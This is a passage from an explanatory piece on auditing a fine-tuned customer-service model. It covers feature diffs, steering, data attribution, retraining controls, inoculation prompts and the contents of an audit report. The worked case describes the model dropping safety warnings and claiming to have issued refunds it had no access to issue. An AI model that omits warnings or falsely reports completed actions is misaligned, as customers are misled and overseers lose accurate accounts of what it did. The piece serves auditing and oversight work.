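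| Fine-tuned model | 71% |
| Fine-tuned model, reassurance suppressed | 87% |
| Fine-tuned model, random direction suppressed | 72% |
| Placebo model | 90% |

Setting the feature aside would have been a false discount. The forecast was almost exactly right, but the model now leaves out many warnings, and suppressing the feature restores most of them. The fine-tuned model gives the warning in 60% of its answers about products and 82% of its other answers, so testing only on unrelated questions would have understated the problem.

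Using attribution, she finds 400 chats in which agents tell customers not to worry about faulty electrical goods. She retrains three times without these chats, and the model gives the warning in 81% to 85% of its answers. When she removes 400 random chats instead, it gives the warning in 70% to 73%. The chats about faulty goods are therefore part of the cause.

The developers then put them back with the agents' replies rewritten to give a warning first, and the rate rises to 90%. The reassurance feature still rises by 0.14 on ordinary customer messages, but it rarely activates on the warning questions. The auditor can now set aside the remaining rise.

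The remaining feature fires on claims to have completed an action. She has already traced these claims to chats in which human agents truthfully said they had issued refunds. She suspects that the model learned to make the claims without learning that they depend on access to the payment system. To test this, she retrains the model with a system prompt stating that the assistant can issue refunds, then removes the prompt. The feature now fires in 3% of responses, compared with 10% after training with a prompt that only describes the assistant as polite.

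This supports her explanation, but the inoculated model isn't safe to release. When she adds the harmless instruction "Help customers with their orders", the feature fires in 8% of responses. She asks the developers either to connect the model to the payment system and check that each refund went through, or to rewrite the replies so that the assistant passes refund requests to staff. She withholds approval until they retrain the model and she repeats the tests.

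### What the audit report should record

Ciaperoni and colleagues provide a model for the final document, which they call a transition report. Theirs identifies both versions of the model and how the developers changed it, then gives the change in behaviour, the controls, the evidence for a cause and the questions that remain open. An auditor who has used the dataset to set changes aside should also record her forecasts and the reason for each verdict. Her entry for reassurance might look like this:

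| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models and data | Exact versions, training settings and the 400 rewritten chats |
| Forecast | +0.14, dated before the diff |
| Observed change | +0.15, with the test messages and typical error |
| First verdict | Predicted and apparently acceptable |
| Tests | Warning rates, steering results, placebo model and every retraining run, including any that failed |
| Cause | 400 chats account for part of the missing warnings |
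| Correction | Warnings added to those chats; rate now 90% |
| Final verdict | Remaining rise set aside, with the name of the person who approved it |
| Open questions | Other products and languages; whether certain system prompts bring the problem back |

The report should also separate correlations from the results of interventions, as Ciaperoni and colleagues do. They say it is an open question when the change first appeared during training, because they hadn't examined any intermediate versions of the model.
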